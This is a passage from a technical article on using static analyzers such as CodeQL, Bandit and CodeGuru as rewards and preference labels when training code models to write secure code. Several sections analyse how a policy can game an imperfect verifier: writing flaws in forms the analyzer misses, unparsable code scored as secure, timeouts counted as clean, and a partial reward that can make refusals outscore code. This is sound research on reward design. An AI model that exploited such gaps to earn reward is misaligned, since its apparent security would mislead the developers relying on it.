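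The team also used reinforcement learning on the model that writes the first drafts, with a different reward. A language model rates the answer's helpfulness $a$ from 1 to 5. For a harmless answer of up to 800 tokens, the reward is $m \cdot a/5 - v$, where $v$ is 1 if CodeGuru flags the code and 0 otherwise. The factor $m$ is 1 if the answer and a reference answer from Claude both contain code or both omit it, and 0.5 otherwise. An answer that omits code when the reference includes it therefore loses half its reward. Even so, the least helpful answer of this kind earns 0.1, while the most helpful program earns 0 if CodeGuru flags it.

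With that reward alone, the model's score on coding problems dropped by 10%, but the loss disappeared after the team added a separate reward for solving them. About 90% of the prompts in the first run gave no signal because all their rollouts earned the same reward. Rebalancing the data only reduced this to 87.5%.

### Rewards for tokens and lines

A finding is tied to a line, but all the rewards above give one number to the whole program. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. Their Vul2Safe framework builds training data from real vulnerabilities, and the SRCode training method uses that data first for supervised training and then for PPO.

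The token rewards come from a much larger language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, rather than an analyzer. It reads each rollout and lists the tokens that implement a security measure, such as a bounds check, and each of these gets an extra reward of 0.2. The same model decides whether the program contains a vulnerability. If it does, a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws is divided evenly among all the tokens. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because a vulnerability is often something missing from the code, which has no token to penalize. They use CodeQL in training only to check the repaired programs in the dataset, along with manual spot checks.

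With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on C and C++ tasks, the token rewards raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure from 30.8% to 38.5% on CWEval, a benchmark that runs functional and security tests. The untrained model scored 28.9%. The version without token rewards used only a general reward model, so the gain could come from the larger model's judgement of the program or from marking which parts were good. Training with one score from the same large model for the whole program would show which of the two helped.

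According to the formula, the penalty for the whole program is at most 0.2, while a program with 40 security-related tokens receives 8.0 in bonuses. A vulnerable program with many checks would thus get a far higher reward than a simple program that needs none, unless the general reward model compensates.

An analyzer could supply line-level rewards more easily, since every finding already includes a position. But the mistake is often on a different line. For `find_user`, CodeQL reports line 8, so the penalty would fall on a line that is correct in itself. Using CodeQL's whole path from source to sink would spread the penalty over lines 5, 6 and 8, although line 5 is harmless too.

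In PPO, moving the penalty to a line may also change very little. REAL uses settings under which the advantage of a token is the sum of all rewards from that token onward, minus the value model's prediction at that point:

$$A_j = \sum_{k \ge j} r_k - V(s_j)$$

Every token up to line 8 is followed by the same penalty whether it arrives at line 8 or at the end of the program, so placing it at line 8 spares only line 9. The value model, more than the penalty's position, locates the mistake. Once it has learned that a query built by joining strings will end in a penalty, its prediction drops as soon as line 6 is written, and the tokens after that get an advantage near zero. The penalty's position would matter more if later rewards were discounted more heavily. GRPO could not use line numbers without a change to the algorithm.

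## Turning findings into preference labels and filtered training data

The trainer can also use verdicts before training starts, to choose which programs go into the training data. The trainer samples several programs for each prompt, runs the analyzer on them once and stores the results. In *rejection sampling*, the trainer keeps only the clean programs and uses them for supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce them. Alternatively, the trainer can pair a clean program with a flagged one for the same prompt and train with DPO.

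The user lookup in the first section has eight versions, six clean and two flagged. Rejection sampling keeps the six clean versions as training examples. Pairing clean versions with flagged ones gives up to twelve preference pairs, but if one flagged version is a false positive, six of the twelve are wrong. Using each version only once gives two pairs, and the same false positive would make only one of them wrong.

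If all eight programs get the same verdict, they yield no preference pair. When all are flagged, preferring one with fewer findings would create a pair, but the preferred program would still have a known weakness. Rejection sampling can still use eight clean programs, but it discards all eight if they are flagged, so the prompts on which the model does worst drop out of the data. This is one reason much of the published work uses a stronger model to repair flagged programs.

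### What filtering leaves in

Rejection sampling removes only what the analyzer reports. In the first section's invented example, the analyzer passed 70 of 100 programs, and 16 of those 70 were insecure. Filtering therefore lowers the insecure share of the data from 40% to 23%. If the analyzer missed flaws at random, sampling from the retrained model and filtering again would lower it to about 12%. But a rule misses the same forms of a flaw every time, so the forms that passed the first round would also pass the second.

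A second analyzer helps only if it flags insecure programs that the first one misses. Li (2025) checked the synthetic data for Secure-Instruct with both CodeQL and SonarQube, a code-quality scanner. In Firouzi and Ghafari's hand-checked sample, 39% of the programs were insecure. Keeping only the programs that Semgrep passed would have lowered that share to about 30%, and also requiring a clean verdict from CodeQL would have left it at about 30%.

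### How often a pair is in the right order

In a useful pair, the preferred program is secure and the rejected one is insecure. With the same invented rates (40% of programs insecure, 60% recall, 10% of secure programs flagged), 80% of flagged programs (24 of 30) are insecure and 77% of unflagged programs (54 of 70) are secure. If each pair prefers an unflagged program to a flagged one, and the two are drawn independently, the pair has a 62% chance (0.80 × 0.77) of being in the right order and a 5% chance of being reversed. In the remaining third of pairs, both programs are secure or both are insecure.

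| Programs and labels | Right order | Reversed | Both secure | Both insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented rates, 40% insecure | 62% | 5% | 15% | 18% |
| Same analyzer, 10% insecure | 38% | 3% | 57% | 2% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, CodeQL | 45% | 11% | 23% | 21% |
| The same, Semgrep | 36% | 15% | 34% | 16% |
| The same, reject if both tools flag, prefer if neither does | 53% | 7% | 17% | 23% |

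The last three rows are approximate. They are calculated from the measured error rates and assume that every prompt has the average rates. If every program for a prompt is insecure, all of its pairs are in the "both insecure" column.

The reward gap $J$ decides the direction here too. With $\pi$ as the insecure share and $q$ as the flagged share,

$$P(\text{right order}) - P(\text{reversed}) = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}\,J$$

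An analyzer with a gap of zero therefore produces as many reversed pairs as correct ones.

When both programs in a preference pair are secure, the label trains the model to avoid a safe form that the analyzer flags. Pairs in which both programs are insecure are worse, because they train the model to replace a flaw the analyzer detects with one it misses. For example, if Bandit's findings were filtered at medium confidence, `find_user` would be preferred to the same injection written on one line.

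A live reward normally has to score every rollout, but a trainer building a dataset can discard doubtful programs. In the last row of the table, discarding the programs that only one of the two tools flagged, about 30% of the total, produces better pairs than either tool alone. The same approach works within one tool. Bandit reports `find_user` at low confidence, so the trainer can leave it out of both sides of the pairs instead of treating it as clean.

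### Pairs made by repair

Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024), in *HexaCoder*, built their pairs by repairing vulnerable programs. They chose this route partly because real examples are scarce. One earlier dataset, collected from open-source repositories, had only 13 C and C++ examples of out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787). HexaCoder covers 11 CWEs, and CodeQL checks each pair twice:

1. A model sees a few examples of code with a given weakness and writes more like them.
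2. CodeQL checks each new program, and only those with the intended weakness stay.
3. GPT-4 receives the program with a report that contains CodeQL's description of the flaw, its line number and a hint based on MITRE's advice for that CWE.
4. CodeQL checks GPT-4's version, which counts as fixed if CodeQL finds nothing.

CodeQL, which Hajipour and colleagues call their "security oracle", has the blind spots already described. If GPT-4 changes the code so that the query no longer matches but the flaw remains, the program enters the data labeled as secure.

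They then fine-tuned four code models on the pairs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Since many repairs import an extra library, the finished model first extends the list of imports and then writes the code. Together, the training and this two-step generation reduced the number of vulnerable programs by up to 85% compared with the baselines, again measured with CodeQL.

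Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues made a larger dataset called DiSCo in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025). They collected 534 descriptions of security issues from MITRE's site and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, and combined them with 75 Python libraries that are easy to misuse. For each of 10,000 combinations, GPT-4o wrote an insecure program, a fixed version "with minimal change", a reason for each, and a short instruction that either program could answer. The final dataset has 9,987 pairs covering 431 CWEs, an average of about 23 pairs per CWE.

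CodeQL and Bandit then checked the fixed versions and reported problems in 37.4% of them. GPT-4o revised its code using those findings, which reduced the share to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it only to 9.4% and made the code worse. In one example, the program passes a filename to the Unix `file` command. After three rounds, it puts quotation marks around the filename with `shlex.quote` and also passes it to `subprocess.run` in a list. Either measure alone prevents command injection, but together they break the function for any filename with a space, because the list form bypasses the shell that would have removed the quotation marks.

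### Making the two programs differ only in the weakness

DPO learns from every difference between the two programs in a preference pair, including length, variable names and error handling. Two independent samples for the same prompt differ in many such ways. Pairing a flagged program with its repaired version removes most of these differences, but not all. In DiSCo, the fixed programs average 20.4 lines and the insecure ones 17.8, so the model could learn to write longer code.

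The two programs in a preference pair can differ in more than security, as an example from Saqib and colleagues shows. The task is to fetch data from a URL with Python's `requests` library. The rejected program sets up the outdated protocol TLS 1.0, turns off certificate checking, and passes the protocol settings to `requests.get` in an argument called `context`. `requests.get` has no such argument, so the program crashes on that call. The preferred program drops the old protocol and checks certificates, but it also adds a timeout and an exception handler. Training on this pair therefore rewards correct use of the library as well as web security.

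Running the same functional tests on both programs would have caught the crash. The check matters most for the preferred program, since otherwise the model could learn to imitate empty or broken code. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected human-written solutions to 4,500 programming problems, generated more with three code models, and kept the 120,833 that passed all the tests. They ran the analyzer Pylint on these solutions to find code smells (signs of poor structure). For each type of smell it found, they paired a solution that had the smell with one that had none, which gave 9,077 pairs.

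The same approach doesn't work for security here, because solutions to algorithm puzzles rarely contain vulnerabilities. Yin and colleagues created 3,145 pairs by injecting flaws into working solutions, using a method from ProSec, an earlier project that also trains code models on security preferences. Injection keeps the two programs in each pair similar, but the rejected one may be code that the model would seldom write.

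### Supervised training or DPO

Yin and colleagues used the same security pairs to compare supervised training on the preferred programs, DPO, and supervised training followed by DPO. They trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured the share of secure answers on the CyberSec benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 70.2% to 86.8% with supervised training, 71.9% with DPO, and 86.4% with both. Across the six models, supervised training raised the share by 12.8 to 16.6 points and DPO alone by 0.6 to 3.5.

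A small example shows how DPO differs from supervised training. A model writes three programs with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss can reach zero with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which makes the preferred program less likely than before and gives most of the probability to a third program that nobody has judged. In security training, that third program could well be an injection in a different form. Supervised training on the first program would instead push its probability toward 1.

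The subject of the preference pairs also matters. Shaikhelislamov, Varetsa and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning LLM in secure code generation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with DPO on CodePreference, a public set of correct and incorrect programs, so no analyzer labelled their pairs. (They also tried 45,748 pairs from CVEfixes, a database of repaired vulnerabilities.) They used the static analyzer Svace to score the results and to choose the test tasks, keeping the 376 of 16,534 on which it found errors in solutions by Qwen-family models. The share of error-free solutions rose from 69.4% to 75.8%, so about a fifth fewer solutions had errors.

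Most of these errors are ordinary bugs. On a secure-coding benchmark, the share of vulnerable code hardly changed in most of the eight languages. It fell from 41.0% to 38.3% for C, rose from 36.4% to 42.6% for PHP, and went from 28.2% to 28.8% for Python. Models evidently don't learn much about security from pairs that contrast correct and incorrect code.

### Limiting the loss to the tokens that matter

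The secure and insecure programs in a good pair are nearly identical, so most of the tokens in the loss have nothing to do with the flaw. In DiSCo, only 15.6% of the tokens in the average insecure program and 26.1% in the average secure one belong to parts that differ. Localized preference optimization (LPO), which Saqib and colleagues introduced, compares only those tokens. With $M_w$ and $M_l$ as the sets of differing tokens in the preferred program $y_w$ and the rejected program $y_l$, the loss for one pair is

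$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha \sum_{t \notin M_w} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t})$$

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_{t \in M_w} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_{t \in M_l} \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})$$

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The first term of $L$ pushes the preferred tokens above the rejected ones by a margin $\gamma$. Unlike DPO, it needs no frozen copy of the model, a simplification taken from the earlier method SimPO. The second term is ordinary supervised training on the rest of the preferred answer, weighted by $\alpha$ (0.05 in their experiments). Without it, their models learned to write incoherent code or code that doesn't parse, which analyzers may treat as secure.

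The sets $M_w$ and $M_l$ come from comparing the two programs token by token with Python's `difflib` library. A finding's line number could identify only some of these tokens. The repair of `find_user` changes lines 6 and 8, but Bandit reports only line 6 and CodeQL only line 8. The preferred program has no finding and therefore no line number. The comparison also handles omissions better. If the repair adds a missing `@login_required`, the comparison marks the new line in the preferred program and nothing in the other.

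The trainer could combine the two kinds of information by using the comparison to find every changed block, then keeping only the blocks that contain a reported line or lie on CodeQL's path from source to sink. In the `requests` example, this should remove the new exception handler from the preference term.

Saqib and colleagues trained each model to write a short security analysis followed by the secure program, and then applied DPO or LPO. The table shows the percentage of parsable programs written for SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python prompts, in which CodeQL or Bandit found at least one issue. The last three columns show the percentage of HumanEvalX coding problems solved on the first attempt.

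| Model | Insecure: untrained | Supervised | + DPO | + LPO | Solved: untrained | Supervised | + LPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 56.0 | 29.3 | 27.5 | 20.9 | 47.0 | 50.5 | 51.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 15.6 | 30.4 | 36.5 | 37.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 14.7 | 27.4 | 37.1 | 28.7 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 11.4 | 33.2 | 38.2 | 38.9 |

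As in Yin and colleagues' experiments, DPO adds almost nothing to supervised training. LPO roughly halves the share of insecure code from the three 7-billion-parameter models, but it also removes most of the coding ability that Mistral gained from supervised training. The security scores come from the same two analyzers whose findings guided the revision of the dataset.

The comparison between LPO and SimPO is not quite fair because LPO uses a $\beta$ of 10 and a margin of 5.4, while SimPO uses a $\beta$ of 2 and a margin of 0.5. For StarCoder2, LPO "without localization" has exactly the same numbers as SimPO, with an insecure share of 32.0%. Another version used the localized term with SimPO's $\beta$ and margin but without the supervised term. It had an insecure share of 8.0% but solved only 27.4% of the coding problems. So limiting the loss to the differing tokens probably accounts for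 most of the security gain, and the supervised term protects coding ability.

### How a flaw gets onto the preferred side

After LPO training, StarCoder2 still wrote hard-coded credentials (CWE-259). Saqib and colleagues think the training data is the likely cause. Many DiSCo examples deal with logins, GPT-4o wrote passwords directly into that code, and some of these passwords remained after revision in the programs labelled secure.

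The localized loss can make this worse. If both programs in a pair contain the same password, the comparison leaves it out of the preference term, and the supervised term then trains the model to write it. In ordinary DPO, the password's effects on the two sides would roughly cancel, although the supervised stage before DPO would still train the model to write it.

The 12.7% are fixed programs that the researchers kept even though CodeQL or Bandit still flagged them. A flaw that neither tool can report would also end up on the preferred side, but the researchers would have no finding that would let them filter it out.

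It is less clear that the surviving examples caused the problem. When Saqib and colleagues removed the 12.7% and retrained StarCoder2, the insecure share was 11.7%, against 11.4% with those examples included, and coding ability fell by one point. They don't break this result down by CWE. StarCoder2 also often wrote hard-coded credentials before this training, and that earlier tendency may matter more than the new data. Larger label errors do matter, since training on the unrevised data, in which 37.4% of the "secure" programs were flagged, left an insecure share of 30.7%.

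### Fixed labels and a changing model

DiSCo ran two analyzers on a fixed set of about 10,000 programs and then on the revised versions, whereas a live reward has to score new rollouts throughout training. The smaller number of programs also makes it practical to get a second opinion or run a few exploit tests. People can also read the labels before the model trains on them. Sorting 100 random pairs into the four outcomes of the earlier table estimates the share of correctly ordered pairs to within about 10 percentage points.

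The drawback is that the labels cover only programs written before training. Suppose the pairs teach a model to stop joining SQL strings with `+`, and it switches to `.format`, which is just as dangerous. Bandit's rule matches both forms, so a live reward would penalize `.format` in the next batch. But if the original model rarely used `.format`, the fixed pairs contain no examples of it, and further training on them won't correct the problem.

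Which model wrote the programs matters for the same reason. DiSCo's programs come from GPT-4o, and lowering the probability of an insecure program that a small model would never have written doesn't do much. ProSec instead samples the ordinary, vulnerable and repaired programs from the model it is training. Those labels still go out of date once training begins, so a trainer who wants current labels has to sample, analyze and pair programs again after each round. By then most pairs may contain two secure programs, as in the second row of the pair table, and the trainer needs to return to the prompts for which the analyzer still flags the model's code.

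## Running the analyzer fast enough inside the training loop

A live reward has to score every rollout before the policy can update, so a slow analyzer leaves GPUs idle. Wu and colleagues trained on batches of 256 prompts with 10 rollouts each, or 2,560 programs per step. They went through about 24,000 prompts five times, for a total of about 470 steps and 1.2 million programs.

The table shows how long an analyzer would need for a run of that size. The seconds per program are assumptions, and the 64 workers share the programs evenly.

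| Time per program | One step, one program at a time | One step, 64 workers | Whole run, 64 workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 seconds | 21 minutes | 20 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| 2 seconds | 85 minutes | 80 seconds | 10 hours |
| 10 seconds | 7.1 hours | 6.7 minutes | 52 hours |
| 60 seconds | 43 hours | 40 minutes | 13 days |

Whether 6.7 minutes is too long depends on how long the rest of the training step takes. Liu and colleagues needed 611 seconds per step for a 14-billion-parameter model on one machine with Nvidia H200 chips, so an extra 6.7 minutes would make that step about two thirds longer.

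For coding agents, which explore a repository and edit it over many turns, the analyzer's delay hardly matters. *Dockerless* (2026), which trains such agents, compares three sources of reward over 7,680 rollouts. The agent took 2,308 seconds on average to produce a rollout, and computing the reward took another 41 to 180 seconds. The slowest reward accounted for 7.2% of the total time. None of the three was a static analyzer, but an analyzer that took a minute per rollout would add little to the total time.

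Short programs leave much less room to save time. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), replacing unit tests with a static check cut the time per rollout from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds for one model. When a reward combines tests with a fast analyzer, the analyzer can take less time than the tests.

### Where the time goes

An analyzer's delay has four parts, and the tools differ in how much work each part involves:

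| | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process start | starts Python | starts the scanner | starts a Java virtual machine |
| Rule loading | imports its plugins | reads the rule files, and may download them | loads the queries, and compiles them if necessary |
| Database or build | none | none | extracts the code into a database, with a build for some languages |
| Analysis | visits the syntax tree | matches each rule against the code | runs each query on the database |

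The times in the first two rows are the same for a ten-line function as for a whole repository. A trainer who starts the tool separately for each rollout repeats this fixed overhead 2,560 times per training step.

*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the three tools directly. A diffusion language model starts with a text full of blanks and fills them in over several passes. The method checks the unfinished program during generation and has the model rewrite the parts that a finding points to. The table shows the extra generation time and the share of secure programs for a 7-billion-parameter model:

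| Analyzer | Extra time | Secure programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 54.7% |
| Bandit | +36% | 62.7% |
| Semgrep | +288% | 62.7% |
| CodeQL | timed out | 54.7% |
| Purpose-built | +6.1% | 80.7% |

The percentages include both scan time and the rewriting that the findings trigger. Still, Semgrep added eight times as much delay as Bandit for the same security score. The purpose-built analyzer reuses rules from all three tools and adds only 6.1%, which suggests that checking the rules takes little time and that much of the delay comes from starting and preparing the tools.

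A trainer can separate the analyzer's fixed overhead from its time per program by timing one call on a single program and another on 100 similar programs. If the first takes 10 seconds and the second 109, the overhead is 9 seconds and each program adds 1 second.

### PurpCode's checks and rewards

Liu and colleagues ran into the fixed cost while training PurpCode. In each step, the policy writes several responses to every prompt, a set of checks grades them, and GRPO updates the policy. The analyzer is only one of these checks, and the training prompts fall into four kinds:

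| Kind of prompt | Number | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure coding | 78,000 | CodeGuru, medium severity and above |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 8,000 | a language model looks for harmful code or instructions |
| Ordinary coding | 46,000 | unit tests in a sandbox |
| Questions about security | 11,000 | a language model looks for unnecessary refusals |

A format check also requires that a response give its safety analysis before the answer and not repeatedly output the same long string.

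The reward is 1 if a response passes every check that applies to it and 0 otherwise, except that a refusal without code on a secure-coding prompt gets 0.8. Liu and colleagues chose this partial reward because the model has to refuse malicious requests and because they consider a refusal better than vulnerable code.

Suppose the policy's code for a prompt gets a clean verdict with probability $c$. Writing code then earns an average reward of $c$, so refusing, which earns 0.8, is better rewarded whenever $c$ is below 0.8. Many of the prompts come from code that CodeGuru had already flagged, so $c$ may well start below 0.8. In a group with four refusals and four vulnerable programs, each refusal has an advantage of +1, and the update makes refusing more likely. If the four programs are secure instead, each refusal has an advantage of −1.

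Two things work against a drift toward refusals. The earlier supervised stage should raise $c$ before reinforcement learning starts, and refusing an ordinary coding prompt earns no reward. In the 14-billion-parameter experiment, the finished model refused harmless requests less often than the untrained one.

### From one process per response to batches

The first version of the reward code started a separate process for each response, as existing training software did. This works well for unit tests, which start quickly. With an analyzer, the start-up time made the loop unacceptably slow, even with many processes running at once.

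Liu and colleagues then packed many snippets into one analysis request, as if they were files in a single repository. This let CodeGuru analyze thousands of snippets in less than a minute. If a step needs one minute of analysis, the analyzer accounts for about a tenth of the 611 seconds.

Let $S$ be the fixed start-up time of one call, $a$ the analysis time per program and $B$ the number of programs each worker receives. Separate calls take $B(S+a)$ and one batched call takes $S + Ba$. With 2,560 programs on 64 workers, $B$ is 40. In the timing example, start-up takes 9 seconds and analysis takes 1 second per program, so separate calls take 400 seconds and one batched call takes 49. If start-up took 1 second and analysis took 9, batching would only reduce the 400 seconds to 361. Batching therefore helps most with tools that start slowly and analyze short programs quickly.

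The step has to wait for the slowest batch, so the batches should take about equally long. Liu and colleagues balance them by total lines of code. Suppose two workers share six programs of 300, 200, 50, 50, 50 and 50 lines. If each worker gets three programs in that order, the first has 550 lines and the second 150. Assigning each program, longest first, to the worker with the fewest lines so far gives both workers 350, and the step finishes about a third sooner. Line count is a rough guide to analysis time, because a short program with tangled data flow can take longer than a long, simple one.

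They also start the tests and the language-model judges before the code analysis and collect the results afterwards, so the step takes only about as long as the slowest check.

### The sampling rule increases the analyzer's load

The analyzer also has to check the prompts that are useless to GRPO because all their rollouts earn the same reward. Since Liu and colleagues' sampling rule divides the target number of useful prompts by the useful share of the last batch, the analyzer's workload grows as that share falls. With a target of 64 useful prompts and 10 rollouts each:

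| Useful share of the last batch | Prompts in the next batch | Programs to analyze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 128 | 1,280 |
| 25% | 256 | 2,560 |
| 10% | 640 | 6,400 |

A good policy writes mostly clean programs, so the load on the analyzer tends to be highest late in training. Trainers should choose the number of workers with that stage in mind.

Liu and colleagues compared their sampler with DAPO's, which restarts the analyzer in every round. Their sampler took 611 seconds per step, 12% less than DAPO's 694. DAPO's sampler also discarded 6,600 of 43,500 useful prompts as surplus.

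The new rule uses the share of useful prompts in the last batch to predict the share in the next one. If the share drops from 50% to 25% between steps, the trainer draws 128 prompts, gets only 32 useful ones, and corrects the batch size one step later. If no prompt in a batch is useful, the formula divides by zero, so the code needs an upper limit on the batch size.

A more serious problem is that a prompt counts as "useful" whenever its rollouts earn different rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are secure and the analyzer has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The group then has a 57% chance of containing both flagged and clean programs, although there is nothing to learn about security from it. With a 2% chance of a wrong flag, the figure is still 15%. As real flaws become rare, these groups make up a growing share of those the rule selects. A group of secure programs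 and refusals also counts as useful because its rewards are 1 and 0.8. The trainer should therefore inspect some of the selected groups by hand near the end of a run.

### What can go wrong in a batch

When a batch contains 40 programs, the script has to match each finding to the right rollout. If it matches them by position and the analyzer skips a file it can't parse, every later program may receive its neighbour's verdict. Unlike ordinary false positives, these errors are unrelated to the code, and the only sign of them in the training curve may be slow learning. Naming each file after its rollout's identifier and looking up findings by that name avoids the problem.

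The programs in a batch can also affect each other. If one rollout imports a module called `db` and another is saved as `db.py`, an analyzer that follows imports could connect the two and report a path through code that the first program never contained. Unusual filenames such as `r0417.py` make this unlikely. Compiled languages are harder to batch, because dozens of Java rollouts may all define a class called `Main`, and compiling them together fails. One program with a syntax error can also break the build for the whole batch.

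Semgrep ignores some folders by default, including ones named `tests`, so a script that saves rollouts there would get no findings.

A timeout is the most dangerous failure, because a badly written script can treat it as an empty list of findings and give every program in the batch the full reward. The failure may also be hard to notice. In the CodeQL row of the diffusion experiment, the tool timed out and the security score was exactly the same as with no analyzer.

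Timeouts do limited harm if they are equally common among secure and insecure programs. When a share $t$ of the programs times out and counts as clean, the recall, the false-positive rate, and the reward gap all shrink by the factor $1-t$. With 10% timeouts, a gap of 0.23 falls to about 0.21. But the policy can influence which programs time out. If very long or convoluted programs time out, they receive the full reward whether or not they are secure, and training makes them more common.

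A safer script has a third result, "unknown", in addition to "flagged" and "clean". It reanalyzes the programs in a failed batch one at a time, so that one slow program doesn't affect the rewards of the other 39. If a program still has no verdict, the script can leave it out of its GRPO group or give it no security reward. Leaving it out is fairer to the policy, while withholding the reward discourages code that the analyzer can't handle.

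Two inexpensive tests catch most of these errors:

1. Before training, analyze 1,000 rollouts separately and then in batches. The verdicts should be identical, and every difference points to a fault in the batching.
2. During training, add one known injection and one known safe program to each batch. If the analyzer misses the injection or flags the safe program, something went wrong, and the script should repeat the batch.

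The known programs would also reveal a failed rule download. A scanner without its rules is fast and reports nothing.

### SecCoderX's case against analyzers in live training

Wu and colleagues object to analyzers' coverage, delay and need for code that compiles. They support their claim that SecCoderX's learned judge is faster and more accurate with a chart of running time against F1 score, covering four benchmarks and two hardware configurations.

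The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, and it favours a judge that flags many programs. If half of the programs are vulnerable, a judge that flags everything has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 66.7%, but it is useless as a reward because its reward gap is zero. SecCoderX's judge has an average F1 score of 67.9%.

By contrast, CodeQL's precision and recall on Firouzi and Ghafari's hand-checked programs give an F1 score of only about 45%. But its implied reward gap on those programs was about the same as the judge's, so a large difference in F1 need not mean a large difference in what the policy can learn.

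The judge's average also hides large differences between benchmarks. If half the programs in each benchmark are vulnerable, the judge's gap is about 0.44 on R2Vul but only 0.01 on PrimeVul, a set of real C and C++ functions. Wu and colleagues used other parts of R2Vul in the last stage of the judge's training, which probably explains some of its success there.

Wu and colleagues argue that tools such as CodeQL are too slow for thousands of rollouts per step. PurpCode is a counterexample, at least for CodeGuru on Python. An analyzer's speed depends heavily on whether it restarts for each snippet. The learned judge also takes time because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. If the reasoning averages 1,000 tokens, the judge writes 2.56 million tokens per step, possibly more than the policy does. The judge needs GPUs, while an analyzer can run on CPUs that might otherwise be idle.

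The objection about coverage is stronger. Liu and colleagues ran CodeGuru and CodeQL on four models' answers to one benchmark and compared the findings with MITRE's 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. CodeGuru reported 11 of the 25 and CodeQL reported 4. Some of the unreported weaknesses may not have occurred in the code, but if an analyzer has no rule for a weakness, batching won't help detect it.

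Whether code must be compiled before analysis depends on the language. PurpCode avoided compilation by training only on Python, whereas SecCoderX covers C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python. CodeQL's newer build-free mode reduces the problem, but nobody has shown it works at training speed on thousands of unrelated C functions. Someone training on Python and concerned mainly with injection has little reason to give up the analyzer because of its speed. For C and C++, a learned judge is more attractive, although the PrimeVul result suggests it may not judge well.

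### Other ways to reduce the delay

The simplest way to save time is to analyze fewer programs. With a gate, a program that fails its functional tests earns zero whatever the analyzer reports, so the script can run the tests first and skip the failures. On one of REAL's benchmarks, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model passed the tests on about 30% of tasks. At that rate, about 770 of 2,560 programs would need analysis. After training, the pass rate was 76%, so about 1,940 would need it. Because the tests must finish before the analysis starts, this approach loses some of the time saved by running the checks in parallel.

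Bandit is a Python package, so a worker can also import it once and scan each new program without starting another process. This probably removes most of the fixed overhead per scan.

Caching helps when the policy writes the same program repeatedly, which becomes more likely as training narrows its choices. The script stores each verdict under a fingerprint of the program's text and checks for a stored verdict before running the analyzer. The fingerprint can ignore spacing and ordinary comments but not variable names, because Bandit's password rules depend on them. It should also include the analyzer's version and settings, and the script should never store timeouts.

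Slow and fast rules can run on different schedules. Bandit, the only analyzer Sijwali and Saha used in their small pilot, could score every rollout, while CodeQL checks a random sample of 200 every 50 steps. At 10 seconds per program, 64 workers finish that sample in under a minute. If 2% of the policy's programs contain a flaw that CodeQL can detect and Bandit can't, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one such program. The trainer can then add a fast rule for that flaw. If CodeQL's findings also count toward the reward, CodeQL has to check every rollout in a group, because otherwise GRPO compares programs that were checked against different rules.

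Finally, a learned detector can imitate a slow analyzer. *SecCodePRM* (2026) trains a model on labels from analyzers such as CodeQL or from human reviewers. The model gives each step of a program a safety score as the code is written, so it doesn't need a finished file or a build. The analyzer runs only once, when the trainer creates the labels. But a detector trained on CodeQL's verdicts probably misses the same vulnerabilities CodeQL misses and adds errors of its own. Running CodeQL on a sample of rollouts would show whether the two still agree once the policy's code has changed.

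## What the model learns where the analyzer errs or is blind

However fast the analyzer runs, the policy learns from its verdicts, including the wrong ones. What a single rollout teaches depends on whether the program has a weakness and whether the analyzer flags it:

| Program | Verdict | What the reward teaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure | flagged | write this form less often |
| Secure | flagged | avoid a safe form, even where the task needs it |
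| Insecure | clean | nothing about the weakness, so the other reward terms decide |
| Secure | clean | write this form more often |

### Weaknesses the analyzer flags

A flagged weakness becomes rarer only if the penalty outweighs whatever else favours the insecure code. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum, with weight $\alpha$ on the verdict and $1-\alpha$ on functional tests. Let $f_s$ be the share of tests that secure programs pass on average, $f_u$ the share that insecure programs pass, and $J$ the reward gap. A secure program then earns more than an insecure one by

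$$\alpha J - (1-\alpha)(f_u - f_s)$$

With equal weights, the secure form wins if $J$ is larger than $f_u - f_s$. Insecure code can easily do better on the tests. For example, joining strings can insert a column name into a query but a placeholder can't, so a model that always uses placeholders will sometimes write a query that fails. If insecure programs pass 90% of the tests and secure ones 70%, $J$ must be above 0.20. CodeQL's $J$ of about 0.23 on the hand-checked GPT-4o programs would be just enough. With DeepSeek's $J$ of 0.08 on RiskyPy, training would favour the insecure form even though the analyzer flags it more often than the secure one.

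Gains also vary by weakness. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) reports results by CWE for SafeCoder, an earlier method that trains on secure and insecure programs without a live reward. For CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs from 16.8% to 79.0% on command injection (CWE-78) but only from 16.0% to 43.2% on path traversal (CWE-22). On improper escaping of output (CWE-116), the share fell from 66.7% to 65.0%. SafeCoder's training data covered all three weaknesses.

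Preference training shows the same unevenness. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, the untrained StarCoder2 had findings in 32 CWE categories. LPO eliminated eight of them and reduced most of the frequent ones. SafeCoder eliminated only one but did better than LPO on SQL injection.

### Safe code the analyzer flags

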